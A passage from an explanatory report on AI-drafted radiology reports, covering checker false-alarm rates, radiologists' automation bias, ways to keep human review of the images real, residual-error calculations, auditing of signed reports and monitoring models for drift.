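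true warnings = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40

false warnings = 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 95

So 30% of the 135 warnings are correct, and the checker misses 10 faulty drafts. The balance changes with the quality of the drafts and the false-alarm rate:

| Faulty drafts | False-alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
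| 5% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |

When drafts improve but the checker stays the same, a smaller share of its warnings are correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the fewest serious errors of the six agents. The rules blocked it 35 times, and only 4 of those blocks were justified.

Reviewing warnings also takes time. Kim and colleagues assumed 30 seconds to two minutes per flagged report. At two minutes each, 135 warnings would take 4.5 hours to review, while 1,000 drafts save only 5.3 hours at Northwestern's lower estimate of 19 seconds per report.

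The greater danger is alert fatigue, in which people who see many false warnings start to dismiss all warnings. One remedy is to issue a warning only when two models agree. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a test in which two models agreed in flagging only 606 of 55,339 chest X-ray reports. The drawback is that an error detected by only one model raises no warning.

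A hospital can also reserve pop-ups for possible critical errors and mark lesser ones in the text. It should track how often each type of warning leads to a correction, and fix or remove those that rarely do. The absence of a warning can also mislead, so the screen shouldn't show a green tick beside a draft when the software has checked only its text.

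## Review and signature by a clinician

Automated checks miss many errors and raise false alarms, so a clinician still has to decide whether the draft is right. This review is the last control before a treating doctor acts on the report. It works only if the clinician reads the images, because someone who reads only the text can't tell whether it matches them.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose the draft report for an intensive care patient's bedside chest X-ray reads "Lungs clear. No pneumothorax. Feeding tube in good position." A reviewer opens the image, follows the tube down and finds its tip in the airway. Proofreading would have missed this error because the text is tidy and consistent. The reviewer also follows the edges of both lungs before accepting "no pneumothorax", because a finding reported as absent needs checking as much as one reported as present.

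The reviewer then checks the whole image in a fixed order for findings the draft leaves out. This includes areas the draft doesn't mention, such as the ribs, the shoulders and the lung behind the heart. If the draft compares the image with an earlier one, the reviewer opens both. The reviewer checks the impression last, because it depends on the findings. The same person signs the report, because someone who reads only the text can't check it against the image.

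A draft can contain more than one mistake, so finding one is no reason to stop checking. In the MAIRA-X study by Sharma and colleagues, 1.3% of AI drafts had more than one omission and 1.7% had more than one wrong sentence. These were about one in ten of the drafts with any omission and about one in seven of those with any wrong sentence.

Huang and colleagues at Northwestern compare reviewing a model's draft to a senior radiologist verifying and editing a trainee's report. The comparison sets a suitable standard, since the senior radiologist also looks at the images. But a senior radiologist can ask the trainee about a doubtful finding, and learns over months what that trainee tends to miss. Reviewers can learn what a model tends to miss only if the department collects the model's errors and shows them to those reviewers.

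### The residual error rate

How much protection a review gives depends on how many faulty drafts get past it:

residual error rate = share of drafts with a critical error × share of those the reviewer misses + errors the reviewer adds

In symbols, R = D × m + a. Here m is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer misses, or one minus the share corrected in the earlier break-even formula. That formula assumed that reviewers add no errors of their own. They can do so by deleting a correct finding, for example, so a is the share of all reports in which the reviewer introduces a critical error. The numbers below are assumptions:

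| Drafts with a critical error | Share the reviewer misses | Errors added | Signed reports with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 0 | 1.2% |
| 6% | 40% | 0 | 2.4% |
| 6% | 40% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 3% | 60% | 0 | 1.8% |

The last row shows how a better model can lead to worse reports. The drafts have half as many errors as those in the first row, but the reviewer has come to trust them and misses three times as large a share of the errors.

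Whether any of these results is acceptable depends on the error rate without drafts. If 2.4% of reports still contain errors, that is lower than the 3.0% first counted in the MAIRA-X study's original reports, but twice the 1.2% that remained after the senior radiologists' re-read.

Small differences in m matter at hospital scale. Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). At that volume, the difference between an m of 1.2% and one of 2.4% is about 1,740 reports a year.

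### What readers do when the AI is wrong

A hospital can measure D on past cases, but it can learn m only by seeing what radiologists do with faulty drafts. Most experiments on this have used single AI suggestions instead of full reports. In the best known, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks). The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

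The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. These figures don't give a value of m for draft reports, because the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product, 30% of the later ones were wrong, and radiologists can reasonably disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories.

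Clinicians in other specialties behave similarly. Elnaeem describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable, and another in which pathologists followed wrong suggestions on hard cases. No comparable experiment has given sonographers wrong advice during live scanning.

A mammography experiment published in July 2026 comes closer to the problem of omissions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers assessed 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases. Readers working alone found a median of 71% of these cancers, compared with 39% when they used the tool. Any memory of the cases should have helped them in the second session.

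Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the tool had missed the cancer. They paused on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when working alone, and each pause was a little shorter. These changes were small compared with the large fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), wrong marks from the AI tool did less harm than missing marks. In the 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Hall notes that the study was small and that the readers had little experience with AI.

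False alarms from AI tools can still mislead the clinicians who review them. In a Munich study of 1,200 patients, five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays without AI and with each of four commercial tools. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. For fluid around the lung and for lung nodules, several pairings of radiologist and tool did worse than the radiologist alone because of extra false positives. Four of the five radiologists nonetheless felt more confident with AI.

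If reviewers miss omissions more often than unsupported findings, a single value of m does not show that omissions are the main risk. Suppose 6% of drafts are faulty, 4% because of an omission and 2% because of an unsupported finding. If reviewers miss half of the omissions and a tenth of the unsupported findings, the residual rate is 2.0% + 0.2% = 2.2%, nearly all from omissions. Training reviewers to question doubtful sentences would then help little, because most of the remaining errors are findings missing from the draft.

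### Planted errors in full drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans, half with a normal template and half with a draft report. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original reports and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts.

Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report when the report started from a draft and 0.38 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The totals were roughly 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, too few to rule out a considerable increase or decrease in harm.

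The setting also favoured the drafts, because their correct parts came from radiologists' own reports and so were more reliable than a model's reading of a scan would be. The screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which drew attention to unsupported findings but couldn't mark omissions. The paper counts the errors left in signed reports but doesn't give the share of planted errors that readers corrected, so it provides no value for m. Four of the seven authors work part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

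### Trials with working systems

In a prospective trial of Janus-Pro-CXR with 296 patients, Bai and colleagues compared reports that junior radiologists wrote with and without the model's drafts. They randomly assigned 20 residents with one to three years' experience to the two groups.

| Measure | With a draft | Without a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per film | 120.6 seconds | 147.6 seconds |
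| Mean time for films with three or more findings | 165.1 seconds | 197.6 seconds |
| Report quality, out of 5 | 4.36 | 4.12 |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 52.4% | 36.1% |

The last row may or may not show an improvement. Residents with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more patients, and they sometimes turned hedged wording, such as "possible bilateral bronchitis", into a firm diagnosis. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the residents' greater confidence. Automation bias would produce the same pattern, and a higher quality score from expert raters can't fully establish which explanation is right.

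Greater confidence may not always be a benefit. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's opinion. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

In the Chinese trial, senior radiologists gave the reports a second review when they finalised them. If the resident and the senior radiologist each miss 40% of faulty drafts independently, a 6% draft error rate falls to about 1% (6% × 0.4 × 0.4). But the errors that get past a resident are probably harder to spot, and if the senior radiologist misses 70% of those, the rate falls only to about 1.7%. Bai and colleagues scored the residents' reports but didn't count critical errors in the final ones. The trial therefore shows that drafts helped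 residents write better-rated reports, but not how safe the issued reports were. It also left out the senior radiologists' time, which could have risen or fallen.

At Changi, eight radiologists with 9 to 24 years' experience reported 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual way, then again with AI at least four weeks later. An image-reading product listed its findings, each with a probability and a heat map showing where it was on the X-ray. The radiologist had to accept or reject every finding before the software put the accepted ones into a report. The median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with AI.

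Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added a finding of their own in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take both figures as signs of continued vigilance. The first shows that radiologists weren't accepting everything, but the second is harder to interpret. The team didn't measure accuracy, so the low rate of additions could mean that the AI missed little or that the radiologists stopped looking for what it had missed.

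### Two studies of impressions

The systematic review by Huang and colleagues contrasts a study in which AI reduced reading time with one in which it increased editing. Different teams ran the two studies on different tasks, and neither study gave the readers any images.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, asked six radiologists to make diagnoses from the written findings of 500 brain MRI scans. With suggestions from the language model DeepSeek-R1, the time per case fell from 61 to 53 seconds and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%.

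The suggestions changed the outcome in 128 of the 500 cases, for the better in 104 and for the worse in 24. Although the average gain was large, in about one case in 20 the suggestions led a reader to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. Accuracy improved for every disease category except subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain that needs urgent treatment. That exception was mainly due to the junior radiologists.

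For the editing study in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) asked five chest radiologists to correct impressions for 60 CT reports. A model had written 40 of the impressions and a specialist had written the other 20. The radiologists changed about twice as many words in the model's impressions as in the specialist's. The model's impressions also took longer to edit on average, though this difference could be due to chance.

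The extra work varied by type of case. For acute findings, editing the model's text took about as long as editing the specialist's. For a mixed group that included lung nodules and scarring lung diseases, it took 23.6 seconds, compared with 9.2 seconds for the specialist's text. But the specialist's impressions were already finished text, so Serapio and colleagues didn't test whether editing a draft is quicker than dictating an impression, which is what a department wants to know.

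The readers in both studies had no scan to open, so the reported times leave out looking at the images, which is the main part of the review. A hospital therefore can't use these times to estimate how long it takes to review a draft written from images.

### Designs meant to keep review real

A department can arrange the screen and the order of work so that a radiologist finds it harder to sign without looking. The evidence for these designs is thin:

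| Design | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the image before the draft appears | Prevents the draft from steering the first look | Tested with AI feedback on X-rays, where wrong advice still did harm |
| Link each statement to a place on the image | Makes statements quicker to check | Heat maps used at Changi, with no measure of accuracy |
| Mark uncertain statements | Directs attention to likely errors | Tested with AI suggestions, with mixed effects |
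| Require a decision on each finding | Prevents one-click signing | Used at Changi, with no measure of accuracy |
| Plant known errors | Measures how many the reviewer misses | Used in a small laboratory study |
| Limit reading pace | Discourages rushed approval | No clear evidence from trials with drafts |

Reading the images first is the most direct protection, because the radiologist commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's. The protection is incomplete because the radiologist can still abandon that opinion. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw the AI's decision and a heat map. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, but incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students.

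The radiologist also needs to record a first opinion before seeing the draft, so that the software can compare the two. Writing a full report at this stage would remove the time saving, so the radiologist can instead tick whether the film is normal and whether it shows any of a few dangerous findings, such as a pneumothorax or a misplaced tube. The software then reveals the draft and flags any disagreement.

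Older guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists says that AI results should be complete and available in the image archive before the radiologist starts, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*. A hospital can follow this guidance and still have the radiologist record a first opinion before seeing the draft, if the draft is ready but hidden until then.

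Links to the image should help with unsupported findings, but links and explanations can also backfire. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* notes earlier research which found that explanations on X-rays can increase reliance on AI advice even when it is wrong. RT Medical, a software company, describes a test on 100 chest imaging cases in which better-argued suggestions made readers less likely to reject correct advice but raised their odds of accepting wrong advice by 71%. This account is second-hand, but the result is plausible because a good argument can persuade even when its conclusion is false.

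Having the software highlight doubtful sentences carries a similar risk, because the reviewer may skim the rest. Highlighting is safe only if the unmarked sentences are nearly always right, and it can't show what the draft has left out. A hospital should test the highlighting on drafts with known errors before turning it on.

Requiring a decision on each finding removes the single "approve" button, but people can click through a list without thinking. The list also directs attention to what the AI has included, so the form should end with an open question about anything else on the image. The software should also block signing until someone has opened the images, although opening them doesn't prove that the radiologist examined them.

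Planted test cases are the only design in the table that measures m directly. The department takes old films with known findings, pairs each with a draft that contains a deliberate error and mixes them into a test worklist. If reviewers miss 10 of 50 errors, the estimate of m is 20%, and the true value probably lies between 11% and 33%. The tests should never use a current patient's draft, because a software failure could let the planted error affect that patient's care. Radiologists should know that the tests take place but not which films they involve. The department should keep planted errors rare, because reviewers who expect an error in every third draft will check more carefully than usual.

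If a radiologist signs automatically drafted reports much faster than colleagues do, or speeds up steadily over several months, the department can check a sample of that radiologist's reports. This is more useful than a fixed minimum reading time, which would be easy to enforce but which a radiologist could meet by waiting without looking at the film.

### Whether careful review can save much time

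A radiologist must still examine the whole image to review a draft properly, so the draft can save only writing time. On this view, a large time saving is a warning sign that radiologists are spending less time examining images. The results from Changi seem consistent with this, because the median time for a normal film fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The whole saving came from X-rays on which the AI had found nothing, where the reader has to find whatever the AI missed.

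Researchers who report both speed and quality can reasonably answer that writing takes up more of the reporting time than it may seem. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of eight readers at a hospital in Aachen. Each reader reported 35 bedside chest X-rays once in free text, once with a blank template, and once with a template that AI had filled in. Four readers were novices (two medical students and two residents early in their training), and four were more experienced residents.

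| | Free text | Blank template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: total time per film | 114 seconds | 51 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Novices: time looking at the image | 28 seconds | 17 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Experienced residents: total time per film | 62 seconds | 24 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Experienced residents: time looking at the image | 8 seconds | 6 seconds | 7 seconds |
| All readers: agreement with experts (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

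The experienced residents cut their total time by more than two-thirds with no significant change in the time they spent looking at the image. They saved the time on typing, and most of the saving came from the blank template, before AI was added. So a fast report isn't always careless, and even 12 seconds for a normal film at Changi could include time to examine the image. The novices' results are more worrying because they looked at the image for less than a third as long with the AI-filled template as with free text, although the drop from the blank template to the AI-filled one wasn't statistically significant.

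Agreement with the experts rose in both groups, but the AI alone scored 0.81, higher than the readers who used it. Readers must therefore have changed some correct suggestions to wrong ones, which count as added errors in the residual-error formula. Khoobi and colleagues had told the readers that the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. In departments that promote a system as reliable, readers may make fewer of these changes and accept more suggestions uncritically.

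One limit of the study is that the readers used the three methods in the same order on the same films, so practice may have helped them with the later methods. Another is that the template covered only a few common findings and had no entry for pneumothorax. With either template, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to areas outside the lungs and heart, so a template can narrow the search even when total viewing time does not fall.

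Other reports of faster work without lower quality have weaknesses. The Northwestern study found a modest time saving and no significant loss of quality, but it was too small to detect rare harm. The systematic review that cites the prospective X-ray study also describes a study in which AI-written preliminary reports cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest, rose from 84.3% to 90.8% in that study, but its corresponding author worked for the developer. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026), Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies cites research in which drafts for CT and X-ray improved both detection and efficiency.

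By contrast, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment with professional radiologists that AI predictions didn't improve performance on average. An average can also hide opposite effects, as in the brain MRI study, where suggestions corrected many diagnoses but made others wrong.

The two sides disagree more about where the time saving comes from than about total time. Saving time on typing does not harm the patient, but a radiologist who spends less time looking at the images may miss a diagnosis. Reporting software usually records only the total time. The pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) showed that eye tracking can measure how much of the lungs a reader covers, but few departments could use it every day. Departments can instead log when a radiologist opens the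 current and earlier images, zooms in or changes the contrast, and compare these actions for films read with and without drafts. If drafts reduce these actions as well as reporting time, the department should run planted tests before it counts the time saved as a benefit.

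## Auditing signed reports and controlling changes to the model

When a radiologist misses an error in a draft and signs the report, the hospital's records show an accepted draft, just as they would if the draft had been correct. Someone has to check signed reports against the images to find out how many errors get through. The hospital needs to do this regularly because the residual error rate can change whenever the scanners, the patients, the radiologists' habits or the model change.

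### What acceptance rates and edit counts leave out

If radiologists accept 60% of drafts unchanged in January and 75% in June, the model may have improved, or the radiologists may have become less careful. The acceptance rate doesn't show which, because a draft counts as accepted even when the radiologist missed an error in it.

Edit counts also miss any error that the radiologist didn't edit. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern measured the words that radiologists changed, added or deleted as a share of the words in the draft. The median was 31% for chest films and 63% for other films, but some of these edits were probably only changes in phrasing. Edits can also do harm. In its instructions for sorting clinicians' edits, *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which covers AI-written hospital discharge summaries, warns that some edits are purely stylistic, some add information that the patient's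 notes don't support and some introduce new errors.

Many departments still monitor AI by comparing its results with radiologists' reports. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States and found that the most common method was to make this comparison by hand on past cases. This is reasonable for software that flags a single finding, if the radiologist formed an opinion independently. It works badly for draft reports, because the AI wrote the first version of the report it is being compared with.

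### How to run an audit

The department's software draws the main sample at random from all signed reports that began as drafts, so that nobody can choose easy cases. It then adds extra reports on high-risk films, such as those with lines and tubes, and extra reports that radiologists accepted unchanged, since nothing in those shows that the reviewer questioned the draft. Many unchanged drafts will be of simple normal films, though, so their error rate may be low.

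The auditor, a radiologist who didn't sign the report, reads the images with the clinical details that were available at the time and writes down the important findings. The auditor opens the signed report for comparison only after this, so that its text can't influence the reading. The auditor also shouldn't know whether the report began as a machine-generated draft, although the wording will sometimes reveal it. Later scans should stay hidden until the auditor has recorded an opinion, because a tumour that is plain on a later CT scan can seem obvious in hindsight on the earlier X-ray.

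The Northwestern peer review is a useful template for audits. Raters scored each report on a four-point scale, according to whether they disagreed with most of it, with a critical finding, only with non-critical findings, or with nothing. The team took equal numbers of reports from each radiologist, which suits a comparison of reports written with and without drafts. A hospital measuring its overall error rate should instead sample in proportion to how many reports each radiologist signs.

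Agreement among the raters was only fair (0.37 for chest films and 0.41 for others, where 1 is perfect). A second auditor should therefore read every report in which the first found a critical error, and some that the first passed. A second auditor who reads only the suspected errors can remove false ones from the count but can't add any that the first auditor missed.

The audit should count reports with a critical error, because counting sentences can hide a difference between AI drafts and original reports. In the MAIRA-X study by Sharma and colleagues, 97.4% of sentences in the AI drafts were free of errors, compared with 97.7% in the original reports, but the drafts were over one and a half times as likely to have an omission.

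The original reports had omissions too, so an audit needs reports written without drafts for comparison. A hospital that finds omissions in 8% of its drafted reports can't attribute them to the drafts if radiologists leave out as much on their own. The software can withhold the draft for a random one in ten eligible films, and auditors can read some of the resulting reports mixed in with the drafted ones. Reports from before the launch are a weaker comparison because patients, staff and scanners will have changed since.

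Extra sampling distorts the overall rate unless the department corrects for it. Suppose auditors re-read 700 reports over three months:

| Group | Share of all signed reports | Reports re-read | Critical errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines or tubes | 10% | 250 | 10 | 4.0% |
| Others, accepted unchanged | 50% | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Others, edited | 40% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The raw rate is 14 in 700, or 2.0%. Weighting each group by its share of all reports gives the true estimate:

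0.10 × 4.0% + 0.50 × 1.2% + 0.40 × 0.5% = 1.2%

### How many reports to re-read

Take a department that signs 1,000 drafted reports a week and has a residual error rate of 1.2%, as when 6% of drafts are faulty and reviewers miss a fifth of them. About 12 of the week's reports contain a critical error. The chance that a random sample of n reports includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.012)ⁿ

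| Reports re-read | Chance of including a faulty one | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 2.6 hours |
| 100 | 70% | 5.3 hours |
| 250 | 95% | 13.1 hours |

The formula assumes that the auditor catches every critical error. An auditor who catches 80% of them has a 38% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 reports, and would need to review about 310 for a 95% chance.

The times are calculated as if re-reading a film takes as long as reporting one without a draft did at Northwestern, about 189 seconds. At Northwestern's lower estimate, 1,000 drafts save 5.3 hours, and re-reading 100 reports a week would use up that saving. An auditor who only notes findings may be faster, but a department that counts the time saved should also allow time for the audit.

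Measuring an error rate also takes many more reports than finding a single error. At 50 reports a week, auditors would read 650 in three months and expect to find about 8 critical errors, so the true rate could be between 0.5% and 2.4%. After a year, with about 31 errors in 2,600 reports, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.7%. Detecting a doubling from 1.2% to 2.4% with 80% power takes about 1,900 reports both before and after the change, or roughly nine months of sampling for each period. An audit of this size can show whether the residual rate is near what the hospital assumed, but it is far too slow to catch a sudden failure.

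### Cheaper evidence

Other test results can reveal some errors without a planned re-reading. If a patient has a CT scan within a few days of a chest X-ray, software can compare the two reports and flag cases where the CT report describes a finding the X-ray report denied. An auditor then checks whether the finding was visible on the X-ray, since a pneumothorax, for example, can develop between the two scans. Pathology results can serve the same purpose for suspected cancers, but they arrive late and don't reveal misplaced tubes.

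This evidence can reveal errors but can't show how often they occur, because patients who have a second scan are usually sicker than those who don't. A report that wrongly calls the first scan normal can also be the reason nobody orders a second.

Reviewing addenda takes even less work but misses more errors. If 1.2% of a hospital's reports contained a critical error and the hospital issued addenda at Northwestern's rate, the addenda would reveal at most about one in nine of those reports.

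A language model can read every signed report and suggest which ones to audit first. *RadCoT* describes one such system, which takes about seven seconds per report with GPT-4o. The system missed roughly a quarter of complex interpretive errors, and a simulation suggested that more of its warnings would be false in everyday use, where errors are rarer than in the test set. A department can use such a tool to find extra cases, but it must also keep auditing a random sample, because a tool that checks only the text will pass a well-written report that omits a tumour.

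### What to log for every case

Auditors can trace an error only if the software kept the details when it produced the draft.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, its settings and prompt, and the checking software | Finding every report a faulty version touched |
| Images and clinical text the model received, including any earlier film | Telling a wrong input from a wrong reading |
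| The exact draft and any warnings | Comparing what the radiologist saw with what the radiologist signed |
| The signed text and each edit | Separating the model's errors from those the reviewer added |
| Times when the draft was ready, the images opened and the report signed | Spotting hurried review and late drafts |
| Who edited and who signed | Directing feedback to the right person |
| Eligible films that got no draft, with the reason | Noticing when films stop reaching the model |

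The hospital has to store each draft, because a text generator that picks among likely words can write a different one if it is rerun on the same film. If the hospital also logs the source labels that Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose, auditors can count errors by source.

UK radiation rules require an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year the department installed it. The year isn't precise enough to trace an error, so the hospital also needs a separate log of the date and time of every version change.

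### Signals of drift

Daily and weekly signals can reveal a problem long before an audit. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 in-house algorithms, which run more than 10,000 times a week. These algorithms outline organs or process images rather than write reports, but the same faults would affect a drafting system.

Two of the algorithms stopped running because images no longer reached them. In one case, someone had renamed a scan series, and the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the hospital's technical systems broke the route. The team noticed because the weekly number of runs fell to zero. The team's software also sends an alert when an unfamiliar scanner model appears or when a setting falls outside the range seen before.

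For drafts, a department can track the number of drafts per 100 eligible films, the share that report each main finding, the share that are exact copies of another draft, and how often radiologists accept them unchanged. A control chart, which Mayo also uses, shows whether a weekly figure has moved more than chance would explain. For a share p among n drafts, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

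If 20% of drafts normally report fluid around the lung and the model writes 1,000 drafts a week, the three-sigma control limits are 16.2% and 23.8%. A rate of 28% one week could come from a new scanner setting, an unannounced software update or a real winter rise in heart failure, and someone has to look at the images to find out which.

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a model's current outputs with those from when the hospital first deployed it. In the paper's example, a software update in week 6 was followed by a breach of the threshold in week 7. The team paused the tool in week 8, went back to the earlier set-up for the affected scanner and fixed the image preparation. They returned the tool to use after a retest, and its outputs were back to normal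 by week 10. The method is fast because it doesn't need a correct answer for each film, but it can't detect an error that was there from the start.

### The case for statistical tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests with error rates known in advance. Patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice that a model has got worse, and average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

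Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Label shift is a change in how often a disease occurs, as in a flu season. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, for instance because new guidance changes which lung nodules a radiologist should report.

The first test asks whether the data have changed since deployment. If they have, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount:

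H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the performance before and after, such as the share of signed reports without a critical error, and τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. The hospital acts when the test rejects H₀. Another test can check whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum.

The main benefit is that the hospital decides in advance how many false alarms it will accept. This matters when it watches many signals, because with 20 independent signals and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each week. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many tests.

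For critical errors, however, their performance test wrongly presumes that any increase is acceptable until the audit shows otherwise. Suppose auditors find 12 critical errors in 1,000 reports before an update and 24 in 1,000 after it, and τ is half a percentage point. The observed error rate has doubled, yet the test doesn't reject H₀, because the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2.4 points. A hospital that kept using the model to draft reports because of this result would be treating a small audit as evidence of safety. After a major change, it is safer to require evidence that the increase is below τ, as in local testing, and to keep the test by Dolin and colleagues for routine alarms.

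Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers are scarce and expensive. They suggest, among other things, that experts label the cases where the model is least certain. That would save time, but a text generator can be confident and wrong, so a hospital would still need its random sample. Their framework also covers only models that predict something, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. It leaves out generative models, which bring further problems such as variable output, invented content and changes to prompts. The same logic applies to an audited error rate, but nobody has yet worked out the full set of tests for draft reports.

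### The Royal College's monitoring advice

The most practical UK guidance comes from the Royal College of Radiologists. Under its *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), departments should list their AI devices, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. The guidance groups the things to monitor under people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles all the relevant images promptly) and product (whether the tool's findings are accurate).

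It excludes AI productivity tools that don't work from images, as well as large language model tools, so it doesn't cover an impression generator that works from dictated findings. An image-to-report system is harder to classify because it interprets images but may use a language model. A hospital would do well to apply the guidance to both kinds of system, since a wrong impression can harm a patient whether or not the software analyzed the scan.

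One of the college's hypothetical case studies concerns use outside the intended population. An emergency department uses AI to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the reporting list. A child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan, but the tool isn't approved for children and doesn't prioritise it. The radiographer sees the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the AI will flag it. The report is several hours late. The department keeps the tool for adults and changes its system so that every child's CT head scan goes to the top of the list.

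The tool stayed within its scope limit, but staff's assumptions about it caused harm. Drafts could cause similar harm if staff began to treat films without one as less urgent. An audit should therefore include films that got no draft, whether or not they were eligible for one, and check how long they waited.

The college also describes an audit of software that detects pneumothorax. In the simple version, staff review every film the AI flagged. In the fuller version, software searches the reports for pneumothorax, and experts re-read the films where the AI and the report disagree. The department runs the audit first in shadow deployment and again in live use. For example, if disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department reviews the affected cases and watches all pneumothorax findings more closely.

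The college's method is sensible and takes little work for a tool that flags one finding, but it has a serious gap when the AI drafts reports. In the simple version, nobody reviews films on which the AI missed a pneumothorax. The fuller version counts a film as correctly negative when the AI and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax, even if the radiologist accepted a draft that omitted one. A department can use the method during shadow deployment, when the radiologist hasn't seen the draft, but in live use it also has to re-read films on which the AI and the report agree.

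### What Assess-AI collects

Assess-AI is a US registry that compares how AI products perform at different sites. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals send it details of the imaging study, the AI's results, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. The college told the FDA in a letter that the registry doesn't collect the images, and the college's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) allows only final reports.

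A language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding inside the skull. The registry then compares the answer with the AI's result and shows the site its agreement rate alongside those of similar hospitals. The college calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it.

The American College of Radiology's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026) lists the uses the registry supports, including pneumothorax, pulmonary embolism, pleural effusion, misplaced tubes, bone age and breast density. All are single findings or measurements, and report drafting isn't on the list.

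Adding drafts to the registry as it stands would produce misleading figures, because it would compare each AI draft with a final report based on that draft. A hospital whose radiologists accepted every draft unchanged would show perfect agreement. Linking to patients' records could help, because later scans and diagnoses don't depend on the draft in the same way. The registry's team is working on new uses and on better reference standards through such links, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026). For now, a hospital can use Assess-AI to monitor a separate pneumothorax detector but has to audit its drafts itself.

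### Changes to the model and to what feeds it

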